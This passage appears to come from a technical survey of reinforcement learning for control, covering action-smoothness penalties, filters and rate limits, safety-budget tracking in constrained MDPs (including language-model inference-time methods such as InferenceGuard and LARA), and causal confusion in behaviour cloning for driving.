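An ordinary action-change penalty worked as well as the new Jacobian penalty when its weight suited the motion, but the Jacobian penalty worked for all three motions with a single weight. It was less effective for the backflip. The action changes at the rate da/dt = J · ds/dt, and the penalty keeps J small, but the body's state changes so fast in a backflip that the product can still be large.

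Ahn and colleagues (October 2026) question whether a separate spatial term is needed. If two states can lead to the same next state, the temporal term pulls the actions in both towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other. They prove that L_S ≤ 2L_T, where L_T is the average squared change in action from one state to the next, and L_S is the average squared difference between the actions in two states that can lead to the same next state.

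The proof uses the average of the actions that precede a given next state. The mean squared distance of these actions from their average is exactly half their mean squared distance from each other. No other point, including the action in the next state, has a smaller mean squared distance from them.

Ahn and colleagues' method, CATS, uses only the temporal term and increases its weight steadily from zero during training, so the policy can learn the task before it has to be smooth. In ten simulated settings, CATS lowered the oscillation score by 63.2% on average, compared with about 38% for ASAP. But they tuned CATS for these tasks, whereas they ran ASAP with previously published settings. In a fairer test, which compared methods at equal smoothness on two robots, the temporal term alone preserved much more of the return than the spatial term when the smoothing was strong.

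Gradually increasing the penalty's weight also helped. A four-legged robot trained with soft actor-critic achieved a return of 3,656 without the penalty, 2,572 with the full weight throughout training, and 4,251 with the gradual increase. However, the gradual increase was less smooth than the full weight, with a score of 0.557 against 0.290 (lower is smoother).

This seems to conflict with the quadrotor results, where the temporal term alone was much noisier in flight. The bound applies only to states that can lead to the same next state, and nearby states need not do so. When Ahn and colleagues added noise to the next states to create more overlap, the policy became less sensitive but also performed worse. Their real-world evidence comes from one robot arm:

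| Method | Within 5 cm | Within 10 cm | Placing a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 of 36 | 3 of 36 | 4 of 10 |
| CAPS | 0 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 6 of 10 |
| CATS | 6 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 5 of 10 |

Both methods removed almost all the oscillation, but the arm still missed the 5-centimetre target most of the time. Jerky commands were only one of the differences between the simulation and the real arm.

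### Filters and hard caps

Engineers can also leave the policy alone and smooth its output. A simple *low-pass filter*, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones, sends the motors a mixture of the new command u_t and the last one sent:

a_t = αu_t + (1 − α)a_{t−1}

With α = 0.2, a jump in the command from 0 to 1 reaches the motor as 0.2, 0.36, 0.49 and so on, and passes 0.9 at the eleventh step. At 50 commands a second, reaching 0.9 takes about a fifth of a second. If the command rises steadily, the motor lags four steps behind.

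A hard cap, or rate limit, passes small changes in the command through immediately and cuts larger ones down to a maximum. With commands between −1 and 1 and a maximum change of 0.1 per step, a full reversal takes 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, but the cap guarantees that no change exceeds the limit, which none of the penalties can do.

Both devices store a past command that the policy's state may lack, as does the limiter between the policy and the pump in the dose example. Mysore and colleagues found in preliminary tests that training with a filter but without the matching history could fail completely. Including the history worked on simple tasks but not on the drone. Adding a filter to a policy trained without one caused overshoot and, in one case, total loss of control.

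Chen and colleagues also tried a filter on their quadrotor, but it failed at all three speeds they tested. In fast flight, the quadrotor strayed from its intended path by an average of 5 centimetres with a reward for small changes between commands, and 31 centimetres with a cap on the size of commands. The cap did not limit how fast the commands changed.

Filters can work if the robot learns with them. *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* trained its policies with a filter that imitated real motors, then, as a precaution, used a stricter filter with a 3 hertz cut-off on the real robot. Such a filter takes about 0.12 seconds to pass on 90% of a sudden change. The robot moved smoothly under all the policies.

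### Past actions or the penalty?

If a policy with past actions in its state and a penalty in its reward is smoother, either feature could be responsible. Separating their effects would require testing policies with both features, neither, and each alone. Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025), in *Acrobotics*, tested three of these four combinations with a simulated four-legged robot on an obstacle course.

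| Previous action in the state | Action-change penalty | Courses completed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87–100% |
| No | Yes | 18.65% |
| Yes | No | 0.20% |
| No | No | not tested |

Both the previous action and the penalty were essential here, and the penalty mattered more. The missing fourth row would show whether the previous action matters only because the penalty depends on it, or whether the robot also needs it for other reasons, such as predicting how its joints will move. Each of the two reduced versions had only a short training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are too large to dismiss.

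By contrast, Chen and colleagues got their best quadrotor flights while rewarding small changes between actions without giving the previous action to either the policy or the critic. Adding the previous action as an input made tracking slightly worse in simulation. They suggest that this is because its meaning changes as the policy changes during training. This explanation is not very convincing, since the states a policy reaches also change as it learns. They report the effect on tracking but not on smoothness.

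Another possible explanation is that the previous action added little information to the state. The state already included the drone's velocity, and the drone moves very little in a hundredth of a second, so the last state, and hence roughly the last command, can be worked out from the current one. This would be harder for a legged robot, whose feet hit the ground suddenly.

CAPS, ASAP and CATS add nothing to the state, so their improvements come from the regularisation and the training schedule. A memoryless policy can be smooth if the state changes little between steps and the policy responds moderately to those changes, as with the broad slope in the dose example.

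Ahmed and colleagues do not state whether their version without a penalty also had the past actions as input, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the past actions. Xie and colleagues tested their action-change penalties with policy inputs that contain no past action. This may have put those penalties at a disadvantage against the Jacobian penalty, which doesn't need a past action in the input.

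Including past actions in the state can also improve control by helping the policy compensate for a delay. In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), the state includes the last four commands, enough to cover a delay of up to 40 milliseconds, and the reward penalizes changes in action. If a separate test showed that such a policy flies better with these commands than without them, the improvement could come from compensating for the delay or from avoiding abrupt changes in action.

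### When a smooth policy is less safe

A robot sometimes has to change its action as fast as it can. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 2 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. If it brakes fully at once, it stops within 0.5 metres. Now suppose a rate limit, meant to protect the motors, lets its braking increase by only 10 metres per second squared each second. The vehicle then takes 0.4 seconds to reach full braking and needs 0.87 metres to stop, so it would hit a person standing 0.7 metres away.

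A penalty on abrupt changes in action would allow an emergency stop but may teach the policy to avoid it. Emergencies are rare in training, so they contribute little to the average reward, while the penalty applies at every step. Regularisation has a similar effect because it encourages similar actions in similar states. The states just before and after a person steps into the robot's path may differ in only a few sensor values.

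The experiments already show milder versions of this. With ASAP and PPO, the return on the simulated hopper fell from 2,902 to 2,691, which the paper attributes to too much smoothing where the robot needed to change its action quickly. That drop is small compared with the variation between runs, so the failed backflip under a heavy penalty is clearer evidence. The oscillation score cannot reveal the problem, because a necessary stop counts as roughness and a robot that never changes its command gets a perfect score.

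One solution is to send emergency actions along a separate path that bypasses the filter or rate limit. If a shield also checks the actions, a limiter placed after it would slow down any braking the shield commands. Another solution is an asymmetric limit, which lets braking increase at once but decrease only gradually. Both solutions require a known safe action. Full braking is usually safe for a slow wheeled vehicle, but cutting power to a drone's rotors makes it fall.

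## Safety limits on accumulated cost

A rate limit restricts how much each command can differ from the one before it. Other safety rules limit a total, such as the radiation a patient receives over a course of treatment, the fuel a car burns between two filling stations or the time a robot spends in a hazardous area. Each step can be harmless by itself, and the current sensor readings rarely show the total so far.

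In a constrained Markov decision process, where each step has a cost c alongside its reward, the *safety budget* d is the total cost allowed over an episode. A designer can apply it to the average over many runs or to every single run:

average limit: E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

every-run limit: P(c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … ≤ d) = 1

Researchers often call the second limit an *almost-sure* constraint, meaning that it must hold with probability one. Which limit applies largely determines whether a policy needs a record of the cost accumulated so far.

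### A fork that the agent meets twice

Suppose an agent passes the same fork twice. Each time, the shortcut gives a reward of 10 at a cost of 2, while the long way gives a reward of 4 at no cost. The total cost may not exceed 3, so the agent can take the shortcut at most once.

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the shortcut | 20 | 4 | 100% |
| Shortcut with probability ¾ | 17 | 3 | 56% |
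| Shortcut once, then the long way | 14 | 2 | 0% |
| Always the long way | 8 | 0 | 0% |

A policy that tracks the cost so far can take the shortcut once and earn 14. A memoryless policy whose state is just "at the fork" must use the same action probabilities on both visits. Randomising doesn't help, because a policy that takes the shortcut with probability p on each visit will take it twice, and break the limit, with probability p². The only memoryless policy that never breaks the limit always goes the long way and earns 8.

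Under an average cost limit of 3, the best memoryless policy takes the shortcut three quarters of the time and earns an average reward of 17. Memory cannot improve on this, because each shortcut adds 6 to the reward and 2 to the cost, so an average cost of 3 can add at most 9 to the reward of 8 from always taking the long way. However, more than half of the memoryless policy's runs cost more than 3.

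### Randomness for one limit, memory for the other

If the limit applies to the expected total cost, some randomised memoryless policy does as well as any policy with memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) cites Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for this general result.

A memoryless policy can match the expected total reward and cost of a policy with memory, because these totals depend only on how often a policy takes each action in each state. If the policy with memory turns left on 30% of its visits to a junction, the memoryless policy can turn left there with probability 0.3, and it can copy the frequencies in every other state the same way. It then visits each state as often, on average, as the original policy, so the expected totals match. With discounting, later visits count for less, but the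 argument still holds as long as reward and cost have the same discount factor.

The result assumes that the state has the Markov property. The state "at the fork" lacks this property because it does not include whether the road leads back to the fork or to the end. This does not affect the average limit here, because the agent passes the fork twice whatever it does.

Most algorithms for average limits use a *Lagrangian* method, which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. They raise λ while the average cost is above the limit and lower λ while it is below. At the fork, a λ below 3 makes the shortcut better on both visits, and a λ above 3 makes the long way better on both. When λ is 3, the two routes are equally good, and the policy has to randomise between them in the right proportion. No value of λ makes a memoryless policy take the shortcut exactly once.

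When a cost limit must hold in every run, the requirements are reversed, and an optimal policy generally needs memory but not randomness. Randomness is unnecessary because, as McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, for any randomised policy there is a deterministic one with at least the same expected reward and no more accumulated cost at any time.

A step counter would be enough memory for the fork, because "shortcut first, long way second" also earns 14, but it isn't enough if the costs are random. Suppose the shortcut costs 2 half the time and nothing otherwise. Two shortcuts then break the limit in a quarter of all runs, so a policy with only a counter can still take just one shortcut. A policy that tracks the cost so far takes the shortcut first, and takes it again if the first one cost nothing.

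| What the policy knows at the fork | Best average reward within budget on every run |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 8 |
| Which visit it is | 14 |
| Which visit it is and the cost so far | 17 |

Remembering the last action would not help either, because that action shows whether the policy took the shortcut but not what the shortcut cost. McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily large even in problems this small, with one state, two actions and two steps.

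### The smallest budget that makes an action safe

Castellano and colleagues study the simplest kind of cost, where each step causes one unit of damage or none. Their example has one state and two actions. Going left earns one point, causes one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state. Going right ends the episode. With a damage budget of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. The only safe memoryless policy goes right at once and earns nothing.

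With an *average* damage limit of 5, the best memoryless policy goes left with probability 5/6. It also earns 5 on average, but a third of its runs cause more than five units of damage, and a sixth end immediately with no reward.

Adding the remaining budget k to the state solves the problem, and k only has to be a whole number between 0 and the full budget. Castellano and colleagues then ask how much budget an agent needs before it can safely take action a in state s. The answer, k\*(s, a), follows from working backwards:

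k\*(s, a) = the largest value, over all possible next states s′, of [1 if the step could cause damage, otherwise 0] + min over a′ of k\*(s′, a′)

The maximum corresponds to the worst luck and the minimum to the safest later decisions. An action is safe if and only if k\*(s, a) is no more than the remaining budget. If the units of damage at the fork are replaced with costs, the shortcut requires a budget of 2 and the long way requires none. An agent with 3 left can take the shortcut once but not again, because it then has only 1 left.

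The formula depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are, so an agent can learn k\* by seeing every possible outcome once. If the rarest outcome has probability μ, about (1/μ) · ln(2|S|²|A|/δ) trials of each action in each state are enough, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the accepted chance of missing an outcome. With 100 states, four actions, δ = 5% and μ = 1%, this is about 1,430 trials.

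Castellano and colleagues call this sample-efficient, and it is for common outcomes. If the rarest accident happens once in a million attempts, the same formula gives about 14 million trials. A guarantee that holds on every run has to cover such accidents, which an agent is least likely to see while learning.

### Sauté RL

With larger problems and costs of any size, a table of minimal budgets becomes impractical. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, instead put the remaining budget z into the state and leave the rest to an ordinary learning algorithm. The name stands for "safety augmented". The remaining budget starts at z₀ = d and changes after every step:

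z′ = (z − c) / γ

Here c is the cost of the step and γ is the discount factor for costs. The formula divides by γ because discounting makes later costs count for less, so the same remaining budget covers more of them. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the formula is plain subtraction.

At the fork with γ = 0.9, the first shortcut leaves (3 − 2)/0.9 = 1.11. A second would leave (1.11 − 2)/0.9 = −0.99, so it would exceed the limit. With γ = 0.5, the first shortcut leaves 2 and the second leaves 0, so the agent can take both without exceeding the limit. A heavily discounted limit permits more harm if the agent postpones some of it. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 for their own method in all the experiments, which avoids this.

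The new z depends only on the old z and the cost of the current step, so the enlarged state still has the Markov property. Costs are never negative, so a run that has gone over the budget cannot get back under it. It is therefore enough to check at each step whether z is still at least zero, and the reward can include that check:

r̃ = r if z ≥ 0, and −n if z < 0

Sootla and colleagues use the same construction but minimise a task cost instead of maximising a reward. In the ideal version n is infinite, but in practice it must be finite. They used 200 in the double-pendulum task, where the task cost at each step was between 0 and 1.

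The simulation program tracks z, adds it to the observation and replaces the reward when z is negative, so the learning algorithm needs no changes.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem applies to any policy that is optimal for the version with an infinite penalty and has a finite expected cost. Such a policy stays within the budget with probability one, and no other policy that does so performs better. The first claim holds because any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make the expected cost infinite. The second holds because the reshaped objective is the same as the original one for policies that avoid the penalty.

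A second theorem covers finite n. It assumes that the reshaped costs are bounded, nonnegative and well behaved at jumps, that the set of actions is closed and bounded, and that small changes in state or action only slightly change the probabilities of the next state. Under these assumptions, an optimal policy exists that depends only on the ordinary state and z. As n grows, its value approaches the value for an infinite penalty.

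For any particular n, however, it can be worth risking a breach of the limit. Suppose an agent is at the fork for the last time, and the shortcut would put it over the budget once in a thousand attempts. The shortcut earns 10 if the agent stays within the budget and −n otherwise, while the long way always earns 4. The shortcut has the higher expected reward for every n below 5,990, so an optimal policy would take it with n = 200.

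The guarantee also applies only to optimal policies, whereas a neural network trained for a few hundred rounds is at best close to optimal. It does not cover training, when the agent has to exceed the budget to learn what the penalty is. Sootla and colleagues list violations during training as an unsolved problem.

### Experiments with Sauté RL

Sootla and colleagues tested five learning algorithms with the budget tracker. In the first task, a motor swings a pendulum upright, and cost builds up whenever the pendulum is in a forbidden range of angles, with a budget of 30. They trained each method five times and tested each trained policy on 100 runs. With the tracker, PPO, soft actor-critic and TRPO (an older relative of PPO) stayed within the budget on every test run. The Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms did not, and neither did CPO, which builds a limit on the average cost into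 each policy update.

They describe the successful policies as safe with probability one, but 500 runs can't establish that. If 500 independent runs all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. Their opening example is a plane that lands safely with probability 0.99, which they say may not be good enough.

In the double-pendulum task, which had a budget of 40, a limit on average cost allowed some high-cost runs even without randomness in the environment. The Lagrangian method and CPO prioritized the task from some starting positions, causing high costs, and prioritized safety from others, which kept the average within the limit. Some runs resembled those of an algorithm with no safety limit.

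Sootla and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the penalty, the policy behaved like ordinary TRPO. With the penalty but without z in the state, it stayed well below the budget and performed much worse at the task. The state no longer included how much of the budget was left, so the policy avoided incurring cost, like the memoryless agent that always takes the long way.

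In the single-pendulum task, removing z, which tracks the remaining budget, made little difference. Every run began near the same position, so the remaining budget at any moment was similar from run to run, and a policy could do without it. Testing on this task alone would have suggested that z is unnecessary.

Since the budget is the starting value of z, the same policy can run with different budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, though a few runs exceeded the limit. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 was safer.

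Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went over budget, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000. In theory n should be large, but the penalty is then far larger than the task cost, which is between 0 and 1. Sootla and colleagues think this difference in scale causes numerical problems in training.

The results were weaker in Safety Gym, a set of harder robot navigation tasks with 46 or 56 sensor values. A few runs broke the limit despite the tracker. In a few others, the policy stayed safe by abandoning the task, which lowered the average performance below that of the Lagrangian method. But the Lagrangian method and CPO regularly broke the limit.

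### Changing the budget during training

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduces Simmer, a method meant to reduce violations during training by starting with a small budget and gradually raising it to the intended one. Simmer relies on the paper's observation that training with a smaller budget usually leads to smaller bursts of cost, perhaps because the policy learns early which actions are extremely unsafe.

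A fixed schedule can't react if the policy starts to break the limit, so Simmer has two ways of adjusting the safety budget. The first is a PI controller, which is a PID controller without the rate-of-change term. It changes the budget according to the gap between a reference budget and the measured cost, and caps how much the budget can change in one round. The second is a small Q-learning program whose states are the budget levels and whose actions are to lower, keep or raise the budget. It receives a reward of 2 for lowering the budget when costs are too high or raising it when they are well below the limit.

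According to the paper, these schedules reduced violations during training and outperformed earlier methods in some Safety Gym tasks. They do not prevent all violations, because an agent that starts without knowing what is dangerous has to learn this by committing some.

The Simmer paper also argues that the state should often include the remaining budget when the limit applies only to the average cost. Its example is a robot with two routes through a hazardous area. Each route is within the budget, but the routes cross, and a robot that switches routes at the crossing spends too long in the area. To avoid this, the robot needs to know which route it took to the crossing.

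The example is consistent with Altman's result because it concerns a single run, while his result concerns an average limit, which allows an occasional run over the budget if others make up for it. The stronger argument for the tracker is that it may make a good policy easier to learn. Altman's theorem guarantees that a suitable randomised policy exists, but not that a learning algorithm will find it.

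### How hard the planning problem is

McMahan and Zhu consider a stricter rule, the *anytime constraint*, which requires the total cost to stay within the budget at every moment of every run. This differs from a limit on the final total only if some costs are negative. For example, a car's fuel use is a cost, refuelling is a negative cost, and the budget is a full tank. A car that runs out of fuel halfway has failed, even if refuelling later would have kept the trip's final total below a full tank.

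Finding the best policy under such a limit is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and no randomness. The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. At each step, the agent either takes the next item, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost, or leaves it. A fast method for finding the best policy would therefore also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

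Finding a policy that satisfies two or more budgets is NP-hard, even when reward is ignored. So no efficient algorithm can guarantee a safe policy within, say, 10% of the best reward unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently.

The best reward can also jump when the budget changes slightly. At the fork, the best reward is 14 with a budget of 3.99 and 20 with a budget of 4. Under an average limit, it rises by 3 for each unit of budget. Methods that approach a solution through small adjustments work for the average limit but can fail when the best reward jumps.

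The hardness results concern the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. McMahan and Zhu start from a total cost of zero and list only the combinations of state and total that an agent could reach through actions certain to keep it within the budget. The difficulty comes mainly from the precision of the costs. If costs are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and a run has 100 steps, each state has at most 1,001 possible totals, but with costs recorded to six decimal places it could have a billion.

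Rounding the costs makes the problem manageable again, but the resulting policy may slightly exceed the budget. McMahan and Zhu give an algorithm whose policy matches the best reward achievable within the budget and exceeds that budget by at most a chosen amount ε, provided no single cost is extremely large. A designer who can't accept any excess could run the algorithm with a budget of d − ε, but the reward may then drop sharply, as it does at the fork when the budget falls from 4 to 3.99.

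Both the algorithms and the proofs still require knowing which costs are possible. If an action appears to have no cost because the model omits its worst outcome, it will pass every check.

### Tracking violations when the task never ends

Some systems run indefinitely, such as a radio transmitter that has to keep its average delay low, so a fixed total budget makes no sense for them. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* deals with this case. Each step has a score g between −1 and 1, and the long-run average of g must not fall below zero. The tracker starts at zero and subtracts g at every step, so it rises with each violation and falls when the system does better than required.

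Its penalty is gentler than the one in Sauté RL. The reward becomes r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′), where z and z′ are the accumulated violation before and after the step. Φ is zero when z is negative, then curves upwards and finally rises in a straight line. The penalty for a violation of a given size is therefore small when the system has a surplus and larger when it is already behind, up to a fixed maximum. Over a run, all the values of Φ cancel except the last one, so the total is the original reward minus a single penalty for the final violation.

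After T steps, both the total violation and the reward lost compared with the best policy are at most of order √T, with high probability. If T quadruples, these bounds roughly double, so the bound on the average violation per step roughly halves. Earlier algorithms for this setting either had weaker bounds, of order T^(2/3), or required calculations with no known efficient method. Computing time still grows quickly, by a factor of up to 32 when T quadruples.

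In this setting, an optimal memoryless policy doesn't always exist. The paper assumes that one does and compares the algorithm with it, so the tracker's purpose is to help learning. A Lagrangian method keeps changing λ, which changes the reward for a given state and action, so the learner has to keep revising its estimates. Including the violation in the state keeps the reward function fixed. The tracker also follows a known formula, so the algorithm only has to learn how the original state changes.

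The result covers problems with a finite number of states, known rewards and scores, and a known safety margin that some policy can achieve. In a small simulation of 32,000 steps, the algorithm had lower violation and lower loss than the closest earlier method. With two other methods, total violation grew in proportion to time. Even a perfect result of this type would allow the total violation to grow without limit, so it suits a target for delay better than a limit on radiation dose.

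### Budget tracking in text generation

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats a chatbot's writing of an answer as a constrained decision process. The state is the user's question plus everything written so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and a separate cost model scores the text for harm as it grows. The paper's method, InferenceGuard, applies the Sauté construction with a budget of 10 for each answer.

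In this case the state already contains the whole history. The text and the cost model determine the cost so far, so for a fixed budget the tracker adds no information. It does supply the running total as a single number, so a value function doesn't have to compute it from the text.

InferenceGuard leaves the language model's weights unchanged and searches among possible continuations:

1. The model writes 128 alternative continuations, each 32 tokens long.
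2. A scoring rule gives a continuation its usefulness score if some budget remains, and a large penalty if not.
3. The best quarter go on to the next round, until the answer is complete.
4. If no continuation is safe, the model tries again without the tokens that the failed attempts had in the same positions.

One version adds a critic with about 0.7 billion parameters. The critic uses the language model's internal activations and the remaining budget to predict whether the finished answer will stay within the budget and how useful it will be. Ji and colleagues trained it on five sampled answers to each training question.

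The search is important because a budget alone doesn't indicate what a policy should avoid. Ji and colleagues also considered adding the tracker to two methods that choose one token at a time, and found it ineffective. The budget didn't affect the score until it ran out, and by then the methods had already generated the harmful text.

The tests used two language models with 7 billion parameters each: Alpaca, which had no safety training, and Beaver, which did. In the table, the fixed penalty is a Lagrangian score with λ set by hand to 5.

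| Model | Method | Usefulness | Average cost | Within budget | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Unchanged | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| | Search, fixed penalty | 6.58 | −1.02 | 50.2% | 32 |
| | Search, tracker | 8.29 | 0.64 | 58.9% | 39 |
| | InferenceGuard | 7.08 | −0.63 | 88.1% | 65 |
| | InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% | 71 |
| Beaver | Unchanged | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
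| | Search, fixed penalty | 8.63 | −4.21 | 87.4% | 64 |
| | Search, tracker | 10.31 | −2.94 | 97.4% | 39 |
| | InferenceGuard | 10.26 | −2.96 | 99.7% | 39 |
| | InferenceGuard with critic | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100% | 39 |

Replacing the fixed penalty with the tracker raised the share of answers within the budget by 9 to 10 percentage points in both models, and the answers became more useful. For Alpaca, the larger gain of 29 points came with the full InferenceGuard procedure, which differs from the plain search mainly by adding a second attempt after a failure. The critic contributed 3 points.

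The fixed penalty had the lowest average cost in both models but left more answers over the budget than the tracker did. It kept making harmless answers even safer, which lowered the average without improving the harmful ones. With Beaver, InferenceGuard barely changed the average cost, but the share of answers over the budget fell from 24% to zero.

That comparison needs caution because the average cost is probably not the total that the budget limits. About 70% of Alpaca's unmodified answers went over 10, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.33. The negative values also violate the theory's assumption that costs are never negative. The theory would still apply if the tracker counted negative scores as zero, but the paper does not mention such a step.

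The theorem applies only if a safe policy exists and the method finds the best one, so the 9% of Alpaca's answers that exceeded the budget do not contradict it. InferenceGuard can choose only among the continuations that the model generates, and after the last attempt it keeps the best of them even if none is safe. A standard refusal with a cost of zero would give it a safe option, as the long way does at the fork. The critic also requires only a predicted chance of safety above 50% to accept a continuation.

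### Dependence on the cost model

InferenceGuard's guarantee applies to the cost model's scores rather than to harm itself, and Ji and colleagues used the same model to guide the search and to count safe answers. A search through 128 continuations tends to pick out those the cost model wrongly scores as harmless, and the evaluation then counts them as safe. The 100% safety rate for Beaver therefore means that the method found answers the cost model scored as safe. An independent judge, or people reading the answers, might have counted fewer as safe.

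In one published example, a user asked how to make someone doubt their own abilities, and one version of InferenceGuard advised building up that person's confidence instead, though in muddled English. The paper does not cover deliberate attempts to trick the model, which it leaves for future work.

### A fitted penalty instead of a tracker

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) returns to limiting average cost. Its method, LARA, scores each answer as r − λc, where r is the answer's usefulness and c is its cost, and calculates λ rather than relying on a value set by hand. LARA can score complete answers, so it doesn't need a running total of cost.

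To find λ, the method samples several answers from the unchanged model to each question in a small set. It then calculates what the average cost would be if better-scoring answers became more likely while the model stayed close to its original behaviour. This average never rises as λ increases, so a binary search quickly finds the λ at which the average cost equals the limit.

The calculation is exact for an ideal sampler that adjusts the probability of every complete answer. *Best-of-N*, which writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, approximates that sampler. For methods that choose one token at a time, Chittepu and colleagues describe λ as a principled heuristic without a guarantee.

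With Best-of-N on two models of about 3 billion parameters, the fitted λ met the average limit. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones met it but made the answers less useful. For Llama, one of the two models, the fitted value was 0.6. Among the methods that leave the weights unchanged, it gave the best balance of usefulness and harmlessness. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model under a similar average limit, gave a better balance.

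LARA is simpler than InferenceGuard and doesn't require a critic, but it allows very harmful answers to some questions if the answers to others are harmless enough. It also applies the same λ to every question. If users ask questions that are more dangerous than those in the calibration set, the average cost can exceed the limit.

The evaluation was more independent than InferenceGuard's because the models that judged the answers were not the ones used to choose them. Chittepu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the answers. Its ratings for Best-of-N hardly changed whether there was no penalty, the fitted penalty or one more than three times as large. They suggest that GPT-4o-mini merges usefulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality, because its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. However, GPT-4o-mini gave better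 harmlessness ratings when CD-Q, a token-by-token method, used a larger λ. It can therefore detect such differences, so the penalty in Best-of-N may have improved the scores more than the answers.

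## Driving policies that copy their previous action

The policies in the earlier sections mostly learned from rewards and costs, and more information about the past usually helped them or at worst slowed learning. In *imitation learning*, a policy instead learns from demonstrations. The simplest form is *behaviour cloning*, in which researchers record what a demonstrator observed and did, then train a network to predict the action from the observation. This requires no reward or practice, which makes it attractive for driving, where recordings are plentiful and trial and error is dangerous. But cloned policies often drive worse when their state includes more of the past.

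Part of the difficulty affects every cloned policy. The recordings contain only situations the demonstrator got into, but a policy that is driving must also deal with the results of its own mistakes. Suppose a policy makes one error in 1,000 decisions while it is on the demonstrator's path, and gets every decision wrong after its first error because it no longer recognises its surroundings. Over 100 decisions, it makes about 5 errors on average, compared with 0.1 if it recovered after each error. Over 200 decisions, it makes about 19. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the number of errors, and researchers call this *compounding error*.

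Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, tested this with a Waymo driving network trained on about 60 days of recorded driving. They started a simulated car off-centre and at an angle on a curved road, in 20 variations. The network trained only on recordings never recovered. Bansal and colleagues then added artificial examples in which the car was up to half a metre off its path and steered back. With these examples, the car recovered in the half of the variations with lower starting speeds. It recovered in all 20 when they also penalised collisions and leaving the road, and reduced the weight given to imitation in training.

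### A stopped car that never starts again

Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds while a camera films 10 frames a second. The driver brakes in the first 299 frames and accelerates in the last one, when the light turns green. The rule "repeat the previous action" is right in 299 of the 300 frames. A policy that watches the light but misreads it 2% of the time is right in about 294.

The first policy scores higher on any test that compares predictions with recordings. This isn't overfitting, because it would also score higher on recordings it had never trained on, where other drivers' stops follow the same pattern. But when the policies drive, the second may touch the accelerator a few times during the red light, but it sets off at green. The first never starts again, because it brakes whenever it braked in the previous frame.

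Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the demonstrator's actions rarely change and the policy can infer past actions from its input, even if the input doesn't list them. Two consecutive camera frames are usually enough, because they show whether the car is moving.

In this example, a policy that reads the light perfectly would do better than copying, because it would be right in all 300 frames. But once a network has learned to copy, only one frame in 300 trains it to respond to the light. If the camera didn't record what the driver reacted to, copying may be the best prediction available, and further training on the same recordings will not remove it.

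### Why the last action predicts the next one

A driver who brakes at a red light keeps braking in consecutive frames because of the light. Braking in one frame therefore strongly predicts braking in the next, even though the first doesn't cause the second. When a policy that copies its previous action drives, that action depends on the policy's own earlier actions instead of the light, so it no longer indicates whether the car should brake.

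de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the mistake with a lamp on the dashboard that lights up whenever the driver brakes. One network gets an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and another gets the same image with the dashboard covered. Both can predict the driver's braking in the recordings, but the first may learn to brake only when the lamp is on. On the road, the lamp doesn't come on until the car brakes, so this network would not brake for a pedestrian. The network with less information drives better. *Causal confusion* is the general name for treating something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's actions as their cause.

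If someone switched the lamp on by hand, the driver would not brake, which would show that the lamp doesn't cause braking. Ordinary recordings contain no such interventions, so in general they aren't enough to tell a cause from a correlate. The last action predicts the next one almost perfectly both in the records of the nurse who alternates injection arms and in those of the driver at the red light, but only the nurse uses the last action to choose the next.

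### Adding the previous action to the input

de Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. One group of policies received the demonstrator's previous action, as an extra number in the control tasks or as a small digit drawn on the game screen. The other group received random noise instead of the number, or the unchanged screen. The networks and the demonstrations were otherwise the same.

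All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. The rewards of policies that did not receive the previous action as input approached the demonstrator's as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies that did receive it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In the game Pong, the policies that received the previous action had lower prediction error but also earned lower reward.

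The previous action was an artificial addition here, but de Haan and colleagues also reprint results from an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. In that experiment, only one of the two policies received the car's recent path.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
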